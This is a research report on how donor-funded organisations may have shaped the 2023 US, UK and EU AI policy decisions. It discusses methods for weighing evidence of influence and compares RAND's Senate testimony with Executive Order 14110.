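# How far philanthropically funded ideas and people shaped the AI policies of 2023

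## The four government decisions of 2023 and the earlier work that donors had paid for

Between 30 October and 9 December 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union made four decisions about advanced AI. President Joe Biden signed an executive order. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and in the same week opened a state AI Safety Institute. In December, the EU's institutions agreed on rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the EU's term for AI that can do many tasks and be built into many products.

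For years before that, foundations and wealthy donors had paid for research, fellowships and advocacy on the same subjects. Much of the money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of the researchers they supported later advised governments or worked for them. Both critics and admirers of these donors tend to underestimate how hard it is to tell how far the money shaped the policies, and the answer may well differ between decisions.

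### What the governments decided

Executive Order 14110 directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions, in eight areas that include competition, workers, civil rights and privacy, according to Harris and Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Only 27 of the requirements with deadlines or named deliverables fall under safety and security. The most debated of these, section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to report to the government their training plans, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws. The definition of such a model in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) depends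 on dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, a compute threshold determined which models companies had to report. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. The order set it at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running perfectly, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that no model had yet crossed the general threshold and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it, so the duty was aimed mostly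 at future systems. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms. Some papers wrongly name Order 14179, signed three days later.

The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, attended with the EU and endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They saw particular risks in frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and wrote of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control. The declaration also covers fairness, bias and privacy, though more briefly. It was not binding, but its signatories undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and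 to develop national policies, which could differ. On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments, the EU and ten companies discussed model testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in that group. Further summits were held in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and their names moved from safety to "action" and "impact".

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Its first evaluations were to cover dangerous uses, harm to society, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. The institute was "not a regulator" and had no power to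 license or block anything. It would not certify any system as safe, and it depended on companies' willingness to give it access. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade if the need remained. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, with a narrower focus on crime and national security that *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

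The EU's rules form a chapter of the AI Act, a much larger law on which negotiators reached a political deal during the night of 8–9 December 2023. Every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that only a handful of models met that threshold when negotiators first considered it. The duties on GPAI providers have applied since August 2025.

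The four decisions differed in kind. A president can issue an order alone, and a successor can cancel it, as happened. A summit needs a host and willing guests, and an institute needs a budget and staff. The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. An outside group that can reach a few officials has a much better chance of influencing the first three than the AI Act, though even in Brussels a small number of people draft any given clause.

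### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work before 2023. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy has supported work on AI safety and governance since 2015, "when few other philanthropists were focused on these issues", its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. By 2023 its grants to the field had reached about $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

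The $330 million covers a whole field over some eight years, and much of it went to technical research, courses, conferences and the training of young scientists. Campos and Schiff also discuss a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, which some people in the safety community think did harm by speeding up AI development. In their account, the field concentrated on technical work until 2023, when it turned heavily to policy. Donors therefore spent much less than $330 million on influencing governments before the four decisions, though no single total exists.

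The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, had separate funding. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021. The institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name, and it often disagrees with Open Philanthropy about tactics. In March 2023 it published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. None of the four decisions included a pause. The letter also proposed new regulatory authorities and much faster work on governance, and governments did act on governance, though not in the form it described.

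Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who gave through Schmidt Futures, had other aims. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President. In 2021 the commission urged more spending on AI and warned of competition from China. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of several people working at the White House science office. Winters wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group that had sued the commission over its closed meetings, so this is an opponent's account. Still, the episode shows that donors who wanted faster AI development also had people close to the White House well before 2023.

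Other foundations paid for work on AI ethics: discrimination by algorithms, surveillance, labour and the power of large technology companies. The Ford and MacArthur foundations supported groups doing this work in the United States. In Britain the Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. On 1 November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, together pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. The pledge came two days after Biden signed the order, so it cannot have paid for any of the work behind the order, but several of these foundations had been funding such work for years.

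"Philanthropically funded" covers people who disagreed with one another, sometimes bitterly. Many ethics researchers regarded talk of human extinction as speculation that distracted from harms already happening. Safety funders, meaning donors who pay for work on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, thought that governments were neglecting the worst outcomes. Campos and Schiff point out that the two communities also share many aims, such as independent auditing. Biden's order built on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document about discrimination and privacy, and devoted a section to equity and civil rights. In its founding paper, the British institute promised to draw on the Ada Lovelace Institute's work. A reader who looks only for the influence of effective altruism will miss these other sources and will probably credit the safety funders with too much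 of what governments did.

### The organisations that the money supported

A few recipients come up again and again in accounts of the 2023 policies.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security. It supplies analysis and data to officials and congressional staff, and several of its researchers have moved into government. RAND, a far older and larger non-profit research organisation, has worked mainly for the US government since the 1940s. By 2023 it also had a growing programme on AI and biological risks, which donors partly funded.

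The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. It researches rules for frontier AI, including which models to regulate and what to require of their developers, and trains newcomers through fellowships. Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history of British AI policy at GovAI. It is detailed and often useful, but they have a stake in the story.

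The Horizon Institute for Public Service selects specialists in AI and biotechnology, teaches them how policy works, and funds their placements in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does technical research and helps other researchers enter the field. Politicians know it mainly for a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

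ARC Evals tested whether AI models could act on their own in dangerous ways, for instance by acquiring resources or copying themselves to other computers. It was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, until it became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. The US order asked for test results on "self-replication or propagation", and the British institute included autonomous replication among its early evaluation topics. This overlap suggests that ARC Evals had some influence, but the leading companies were also discussing the same danger by then.

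### ChatGPT and the demand for ideas

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, and ministers who had never thought much about AI needed a position on it. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the institute's founding paper.

Governments facing a popular, poorly understood and fast-improving technology would probably have done something regardless of who received grants, which makes it harder to credit donors with the policies of 2023. A funded proposal that resembles the eventual policy could have been one cause of it, or it could have been a sensible idea that officials would have reached by themselves under the same pressure.

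But ChatGPT also made the earlier grants more valuable. Officials suddenly needed people who could explain what these models might do and how they could be regulated. Campos and Schiff describe a surge of opportunities and demands for the small number of experts in the field. Many of those experts had spent years on questions that almost nobody else was paid to study. So ChatGPT's release, the best rival explanation for the policies, is also what would have let the funded work influence them. Quite possibly, neither would have produced the policies alone.

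The timing in Britain fits that reading better than the view that ChatGPT was the only cause. ChatGPT was four months old when the government published its AI white paper in March 2023, and ministers still wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on models of this kind. The new taskforce was at first meant largely to build British capability and encourage adoption. By June the government had turned it towards safety and announced a summit. GPT-4 had come out in mid-March. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the underlying technology, had left Google to speak freely about its dangers, and the heads of three leading AI companies had met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The same weeks brought the pause letter and the extinction statement, both from organisations that donors supported. Public alarm in mid-2023 was therefore partly a product of funded work, which makes it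 hard to separate the effect of the alarm from the effect of the funding.

Open Philanthropy also rapidly increased its policy grants after ChatGPT drew attention to AI, according to Campos and Schiff. ChatGPT could have driven both the spending and the government activity, so a rise in both through 2023 would be weak evidence that the grants shaped policy.

Open Philanthropy kept funding AI policy in 2024 and issued its first open call for proposals in that area, but Berger reports "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023". California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and a more organised lobby against such regulation appeared. Berger wonders whether safety advocates had overreached. Whatever the reason, the run of policies did not continue even though the funding did, which is rough evidence that the political moment mattered a great deal. We cannot tell from this how governments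 would have used that moment without the experts and proposals.

### Four questions to ask of each decision

A claim that donors "influenced" one of these policies can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may not support another.

- Did the funded work affect whether the decision happened? The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so nobody needs to explain the existence of an EU law on AI by the events of 2023. The live issue in Brussels is whether the Act would have had binding duties for general-purpose models. For the Bletchley summit, which had no such predecessor, the question is wide open.

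- Did it affect when the decision happened? Ritchie and colleagues describe the summit as a focal point for other governments to set out their positions, and Biden signed the order two days before it began. Someone who helped to bring the summit about might have hastened the American order without contributing a word to it.

- Did it affect what the decision said? A number or a definition can matter more than its length suggests. The 10²⁶ threshold fills a few lines of an order with more than 100 actions, but it settled which companies had to report. Proof that a funded researcher supplied that figure would say nothing about the order's sections on workers or visas.

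- Did it affect who carried the decision out? In Britain the taskforce's research team became the first core of the AI Safety Institute. The people recruited in the summer of 2023 were in a position to choose what the institute tested and how, even if ministers had founded it for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

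## What counts as evidence that funded work influenced a policy

All four of those questions are about causes, and political scientists have struggled for decades to show that an outside group caused a government to do anything. Under the usual definition, a group has influence over a decision when its preferences are among the causes. This is hard to show because officials make each decision under many pressures and mostly in private, and nobody can rerun the decision without the group.

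A claim about donors is harder still to prove, because the money must have changed what researchers or advocates did, and their work must then have changed what the government did. The first step is easy to overlook when arguing about the second. If a professor would have written the same report on a university salary, the foundation that paid for it had no influence through it, however closely ministers read the report.

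### Three ways of measuring influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür sorted research on lobbying in Brussels into three methods. Most of that research is about firms, trade associations and campaign groups, but the difficulties of measuring influence are almost the same for research institutes.

The easiest method is to survey the groups themselves, their competitors or outside experts about who they think had influence. Political scientists call the result attributed influence. Well-placed respondents can take account of private conversations that were never written down, but the method measures perceptions. Groups exaggerate their influence to impress their members (and presumably their donors), or play it down so that opponents do not organise against them. Officials tend to insist that nobody outside government swayed them.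 Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power. Experts may simply repeat what everybody already believes, or generalise from one famous case.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used this method on AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy; agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and advocacy in 13. The answers are a good guide to where to look for influence, but they do not show how often companies got their way. Interviews about safety funders would have the same limitation, probably to a greater degree, since many interviewees would have read the same few press articles about those funders.

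The second method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what the government did. A closer match counts as more influence. Dür divided the EU's position in the Doha round of world trade talks into 19 points and checked how many matched what business had demanded. The method doesn't require observing any lobbying, so it can detect influence exercised in secret. It can also cover many decisions at once, so errors about single cases may cancel out.

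A policy can match a group's preferences for reasons other than the group's influence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule that fits one group's preferences does not by itself show that the group captured the regulator. A think tank that publishes forty recommendations will find a few of them in almost any later law. A poor match can also mislead, because a group that got nothing it asked for may still have stopped opposing groups from getting something it liked even less. A simple count also ignores how much each point mattered. In Dür's example, a group wins only a fifth of the points at issue, but those are all the points it really cared about.

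Process tracing, the third method, tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation would leave. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded, whether the decision changed, and whether the group was pleased with the result. Maria Green Cowles used process tracing to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large firms, helped get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. She based this on the club's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

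Researchers who trace a process nearly always find gaps in the record, and may assume that an undocumented event did not happen. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but they rely on the same self-serving and faulty memories that make attributed influence unreliable. It is also unclear how much influence counts as "a lot". Dür discusses a case study of a forum of oil companies that helped to prevent a European compensation fund for oil spills, which it had vehemently opposed. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Many of the disputed passages in AI policy are technical, so the same problem is bound to come up.

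Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it. He recommends combining them but admits there is no rule for what to do when they disagree. But with only four decisions to explain, errors have little chance to cancel out, so this report has to rely mainly on process tracing. The tracing has to start early, because a researcher who watches only the final negotiations may see no lobbying and conclude that nobody had influence, when a group had shaped the first draft and had no need to intervene later. Research institutes do much of their work before there is a draft.

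### Four tests for a single clue

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for weighing clues. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorted the tests by whether a clue must be there if the explanation is true and whether the clue is enough to establish the explanation.

An invented case illustrates all four. A foundation-funded research institute proposes that hospitals report failures of diagnostic AI within nine days. A year later, the health ministry makes nine-day reporting compulsory.

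A *straw in the wind* makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely without settling the question. Suppose the ministry's explanatory note cites the institute's paper. Officials who took the idea from the paper would probably cite it, but so might officials who had already decided and wanted support. A study by Love, discussed by Tran and colleagues, gives reason to be cautious about such citations. It examined 854 American federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love suggests that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court.

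A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention, although passing proves little. In the invented case, the proposal must have reached somebody in the ministry before the ministry settled on nine days. If dated drafts contain the nine-day rule months before the institute thought of it, the claim fails. If the proposal came first, the claim survives, but so do the claims of everybody else who wrote to the ministry in time. Hoop tests are easy to design badly. If the test required the text to have changed after a group got involved, a group that had persuaded officials to keep a clause they were about to drop would fail it despite its influence.

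Finding a *smoking gun* comes close to establishing an explanation, while not finding one weakens the explanation only a little. Here it could be an email in which the official drafting the rule tells a colleague that the original plan was thirty days and that the figure of nine came from the institute's memo. Most cases of real influence produce no such email, or none that an outsider will ever read.

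A *doubly decisive* test can either confirm influence or rule it out. If the ministry kept a complete log of who proposed each change and why the minister accepted it, an entry naming the institute would confirm its role, and an entry naming a doctors' association instead would rule it out. Governments rarely keep such logs, let alone publish them. BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance for people who evaluate programmes, warns that this kind of evidence is rarely available.

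Collier thinks researchers can sometimes get the same result by combining weaker tests. He illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer. Two suspects fail hoop tests, which leaves the horse, and several straw-in-the-wind clues then suggest that it kicked him. The method requires a complete list of suspects, which nobody can be sure of having in politics.

The category a piece of evidence belongs to also depends on what the investigator already knows. In the same story, the dead man has a surgical knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun for his plan to injure the horse if such knives are extraordinarily rare, but only a straw in the wind if they are merely unusual. Similarly, two people who agree that an AI law and a think-tank report share a phrase may disagree about how much the match matters, because one knows that the phrase was in common use and the other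 believes that the think tank coined it.

### Weighing clues with numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four names altogether, since clues differ in strength by degrees. They ask two things about any clue: how probable it would be if the explanation were true, and how probable it would be if a specific rival were true instead. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

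odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (probability of the clue if influence was real ÷ probability of the clue if it was not)

The table applies this to the nine-day rule, using invented probabilities throughout. Each row starts again from a 50% chance that the institute influenced the rule.

| Clue | Probability if influence was real | Probability if not | Chance of influence if the clue turns up | Chance of influence if it does not |
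|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry cites the paper (straw in the wind) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 36% |
| Record of contact before the draft (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Official's email (smoking gun) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 97% | 41% |
| Log names the institute (doubly decisive) | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

The citation is twice as likely if influence was real, so even odds become two to one, or a 67% probability of influence. The email is thirty times as likely, so even odds become thirty to one, or about 97%. The chance of finding no record of contact is 0.05 if influence was real and 0.5 if it was not, so even odds fall to one to ten, or about 9%.

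Finding the email would raise the chance that the institute had influence far more than finding the citation would, even though the email is less likely to exist. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two columns. People who suspect donors of influence often look only at the first column, asking whether a clue is what they would expect if the donors had been influential. The record of contact is almost certain to exist if the institute had influence, but finding it raises the chance only to 66%, because ministries hear from many institutes.

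The conclusion also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who initially gave the institute a one-in-ten chance would reach only 77% after reading the same email. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels and suggest that a decisive clue should carry about 30, which is a likelihood ratio of a thousand to one. The invented email carries about 15 decibels.

"If it was not" also needs to refer to a specific alternative explanation, as Fairfield and Charman show with a Chilean tax reform. In 2005 the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax break for the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the president had publicly challenged the opposition to show that it cared about inequality. Members of the governing coalition told her that they had considered abolishing the tax break several times before but had always given up because the right resisted. One rival explanation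 is that Chile's political institutions encourage parties to agree. But those institutions had not changed, so they should have produced agreement earlier too. Fairfield and Charman judge that the testimony favors her explanation over this rival by 30 decibels, or 1,000 to one. Another rival explanation is that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. The same testimony favors her explanation over that one by only 3 decibels, or about two to one. Evidence that donors influenced a policy can likewise be very strong against one alternative and nearly useless against another.

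#### Repeated reports

Suppose a magazine, a book and a podcast each report that the institute was behind the nine-day rule, and that any one of these reports alone would raise even odds to two to one. If the reports were independent, together they would raise the odds to eight to one, or 89%. But if all three rely on the same former employee, the second and third add almost nothing, because we would expect them to repeat the first whether or not it is true, and the odds stay at about two to one.

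In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman counted statements by a finance ministry official and the former president as one piece of evidence, because the two had presumably talked often and shared a view of what had happened. They also advise treating the fact that a person said something as the evidence, and asking whether the person would have said it even if it were false. A non-profit's annual report is weak evidence that it changed a law, because non-profits tell their donors such things whether or not they are true.

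#### Missing evidence and secrecy

The 9% in the table is based on the assumption that any existing record of contact would be visible. If only one in five such records ever becomes public, the chance of seeing one is 0.19 with influence and 0.10 without it, so the chance of finding nothing is 0.81 with influence and 0.90 without it. Finding no record then lowers the chance of influence only from 50% to about 47%.

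The lack of any record of influence is stronger evidence against it in a parliament that publishes its amendments than in the private office of a head of government. Secrecy makes a missing record less informative, but it is not evidence of influence. Treating every missing document as a sign of a cover-up makes the claim of influence impossible to test.

#### The limits of the arithmetic

Nobody knows whether the right number for a real email is 0.01 or 0.05, and Fairfield and Charman concede that figures may hide vagueness behind false precision. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform used only six clues but ran longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, go further and call the evaluation of advocacy "a form of trained judgment" rather than a scientific method.

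That seems right about real cases, and putting a percentage on any of the decisions of 2023 would be a mistake. The arithmetic is still useful because people have to name the rival explanation to do it. When two people disagree, it also helps them find out whether they differ about the clue or had different expectations before they saw it.

Even the email would show only contribution, meaning that the institute's work was one of the causes of the nine-day rule. It would not show counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that work. If a doctors' association had been about to send the ministry the same proposal, the institute would still have caused the rule, but patients would have ended up with much the same protection without the institute. A brief comment at the right moment, on the other hand, may contribute little and still change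 the outcome. Process tracing is much better at finding contributions than counterfactual influence, and when several causes were each sufficient (overdetermination), work can contribute to a policy without having any counterfactual influence on it.

### Five rival explanations

Any claim that funded work shaped one of the 2023 policies must be weighed against at least five other explanations: company lobbying, officials' own plans, earlier law, public alarm, and the possibility that donors chose people who already agreed with them.

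AI companies had far more money than the non-profits, and they knew more about their own models. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how such companies influence regulation and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. So company lobbying is a natural explanation for a voluntary commitment or a generous exemption. It explains a strict duty less well, unless the leading firms expected the duty to burden their competitors more.

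Official consultations may be the wrong place to look for corporate lobbying. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 public comments to American agencies on AI and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after controlling for comment length. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. If companies did shape the policies, they probably did so largely by other routes, such as meetings and sharing technical information, which are less well documented.

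Officials may also have already wanted a new power for years and used a funded report because it was convenient. The best evidence for this explanation is documents that predate the funded work, such as internal strategies, budget requests or consultation papers. Later interviews are much less helpful, because an official who says "we were going to do it anyway" may be right or may only be protecting the department's reputation.

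Earlier law can explain much of a new policy's text. Drafters reuse definitions and reporting duties that courts already understand, and a government acting without new legislation can only do what existing statutes allow. The Defense Production Act, for example, limited what form the reporting rules in Biden's order could take, whatever any think tank had recommended. Researchers can test this explanation by looking for the same provision in older rules on other subjects. If they find it, its resemblance to a funded proposal is much weaker evidence of influence, because the think tank and the government may both have copied the older rule.

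Public alarm is a confounder. As Dür points out, researchers tend to give a group too much credit for getting something that voters also wanted. Timing can help a little, since alarm that began after officials had made a decision cannot explain it. But funded campaigns helped raise the alarm of 2023, so a researcher should credit donors with some of that public concern, though not all of it.

Rival explanations like these can be true together, as a 2019 addendum to Collier's article stresses, drawing on work by Sherry Zaks. Evidence for company lobbying is therefore not automatically evidence against a think tank's influence. The simple form of Bayes' rule above does require alternatives that exclude one another, so Fairfield and Charman treat each mixture as a separate hypothesis: mostly one cause, both about equally, or mostly the other. For AI policy, a mixture is often the most plausible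 explanation, but also the hardest to confirm, because almost any evidence is compatible with it.

### When donors choose people who already agree

The last rival explanation for the link between the money and the work is that donors choose people who already agree with them. A donor who worries about catastrophic risks from AI looks for researchers who share that worry, and for fellows who want to work on those risks in government. If those people later argue for strict rules on powerful models, their views will match the donor's, but the grant may not have changed anyone's opinion.

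A list of officials who once held a grant from a foundation does not by itself show that the foundation influenced policy, because the same list would appear if the foundation and the government had separately picked the most prominent people in a very small field.

Even when donors select people who already agree with them, their money can matter. A grant can let a convinced person work on a problem full time, or give an unknown graduate the standing to get a meeting. It can also keep someone in policy who would otherwise have gone to work for a company. In each case the donor changes who is available and how much they can do, without persuading anyone. Dür lists the choice of decision-makers as a separate channel of influence, and warns that researchers will miss it if they measure only how far lobbying moved decision-makers' positions. Selection can therefore lead us to overestimate how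 much donors persuaded people and to underestimate how much they changed who took part in policymaking.

Some evidence can separate these possibilities. A researcher's publications from before their first grant show whether they already held the opinion when the money came. The later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship give a rough idea of what the successful ones would have done without it, although selectors presumably had some reason for preferring the people they chose. If a ministry had approached someone about a job before the foundation approached them, the foundation can hardly take credit for the appointment.

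## Comparing texts: RAND's recommendations and the US executive order

People who argue that an outside group influenced a policy usually point first to similar wording. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, did so in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024. He wrote that Biden's order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" a RAND official had given Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The official, Jeff Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order.

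Cruz supported the claim only with a footnote citing both documents. He opposed the order, which he saw as part of a campaign to censor Americans, and parts of his letter are careless. For example, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Readers can still check the claim themselves, because the testimony and the order are both public.

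### The six recommendations and the order's text

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that advanced AI could eventually let a lone attacker cause a pandemic. He wanted the government to oversee the hardware, training and release of powerful models, and to control gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order and could unknowingly supply parts of a dangerous virus.

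The table compares RAND's recommendations with two sections of the order: section 4.2, on powerful models and computing clusters, and section 4.4, on biological and other weapons. "Adopted" means that the order imposed much the same duty, "weakened" means that its measure was narrower or softer, and "absent" means that neither section contains the measure. The quotations come from the Federal Register text.

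| Alstott's recommendation | Operative words of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them to the government | 4.2(a): owners must "report any such acquisition, development, or possession, including the existence and location" | Adopted, with a higher threshold |
| 1, continued. Clusters check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | 4.2(c): Commerce must propose rules for reports "when a foreign person transacts" with a US cloud provider to train a large model | Weakened |
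| 2. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them against theft and leaks | 4.2(a): developers must report "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights" | Weakened, with the same threshold |
| 3. Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | 4.2(a): developers must report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" | Absent; reports of developers' own tests instead |
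| 4. A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | None | Absent |
| 5. Sellers of synthetic genes and synthesis machines check their customers | 4.4(b): a framework must cover "customer screening approaches to support due diligence" | Weakened |
| 6. Sellers must screen fragments above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | 4.4(b): a framework must "encourage providers" to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening | Weakened, with no length set |

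None of the six recommendations went into the order in full. Five have a counterpart if any provision on the same subject counts as a match, but the safe harbour has none in either section. The closest provision, in section 8, is a safe harbour of a kind, but it concerns health care, not frontier AI. Biden ordered a programme to collect reports of clinical errors involving AI, working with Patient Safety Organizations, to which American hospitals can report mistakes in confidence.

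Even the duty that the order adopted was looser than the one Alstott proposed. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁰, or half as many if one counts 8-bit operations, whereas Alstott had suggested a threshold of 10,000 chips. He also wanted the clusters to have adequate cybersecurity, which section 4.2 does not require.

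The order replaced the recommended duty to protect models with a duty to report how they were protected. A company with poor protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could have complied by describing that protection accurately. Officials would have learned of the weakness and might have pressed the company to fix it, but section 4.2 gave them no power to require better protection.

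The recommendations and the order differ most on independent assessment. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. He wanted a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals during it and a rigorous review before release, when a model could be held back until its developer had fixed the problems. Under the order, developers had to report how their models performed in red-team tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until NIST had written that guidance, they had to report results only from tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had run none would have had no results to report.

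The order required developers to report on their own tests, but nobody outside the company had to examine the model, and the Commerce Department could not delay its release. Elsewhere in section 4, Biden told the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating dangerous capabilities. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that might help someone make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations, which left the question of compulsory evaluations for later. The phrase "independent evaluation" appears in section 10.1, where it concerns the claims of firms that sell AI to the government.

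Government testing came later, by agreement with the companies. In August 2024, while Biden was still president, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, test their models before release. The institute published its first results that November. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, most major American developers had agreed with the Commerce Department by mid-2026 to have their models tested for national security risks before release. The model-sharing provisions in Trump's order of June 2026 were also voluntary. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system.

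### Why the order was weaker

One possible reason is that the companies lobbied for reporting requirements and against anything stronger. Another is that a president acting without Congress can demand information from firms under the Defense Production Act much more easily than he can stop them from releasing a product. Protecting companies from the legal consequences of what they disclose also normally takes a statute.

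The customer checks follow the same pattern. Biden based the cloud computing rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which concerns foreign threats, and they covered only foreign customers. For gene synthesis, he relied on conditions attached to federal research funding. Section 4.4(b) gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier with no federally funded customers could have ignored the framework.

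Nearly every difference between the testimony and the order is therefore what one would expect either if officials had liked all of Alstott's ideas and used the powers they had, or if companies had persuaded them to drop the demanding parts. Comparing the texts can't distinguish between these explanations, so "weakened" in the table doesn't measure how little officials listened to RAND.

### Earlier sources of the same clauses

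Alstott's testimony cannot have prompted the order, because the White House had announced on 21 July 2023 that it was developing one. Government agencies take months to agree on an order with more than 100 actions, so officials may well have had a draft of section 4.2 by mid-September. Alstott could have been repeating in public what RAND had already advised in private, or supporting measures that he knew were coming.

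The mismatches between the two texts give a little evidence of where RAND's list came from. Someone merely describing a White House draft would have had little reason to add independent assessors, a power to hold models back and a safe harbour. The list was probably RAND's own, although officials could have thought of some of the items first.

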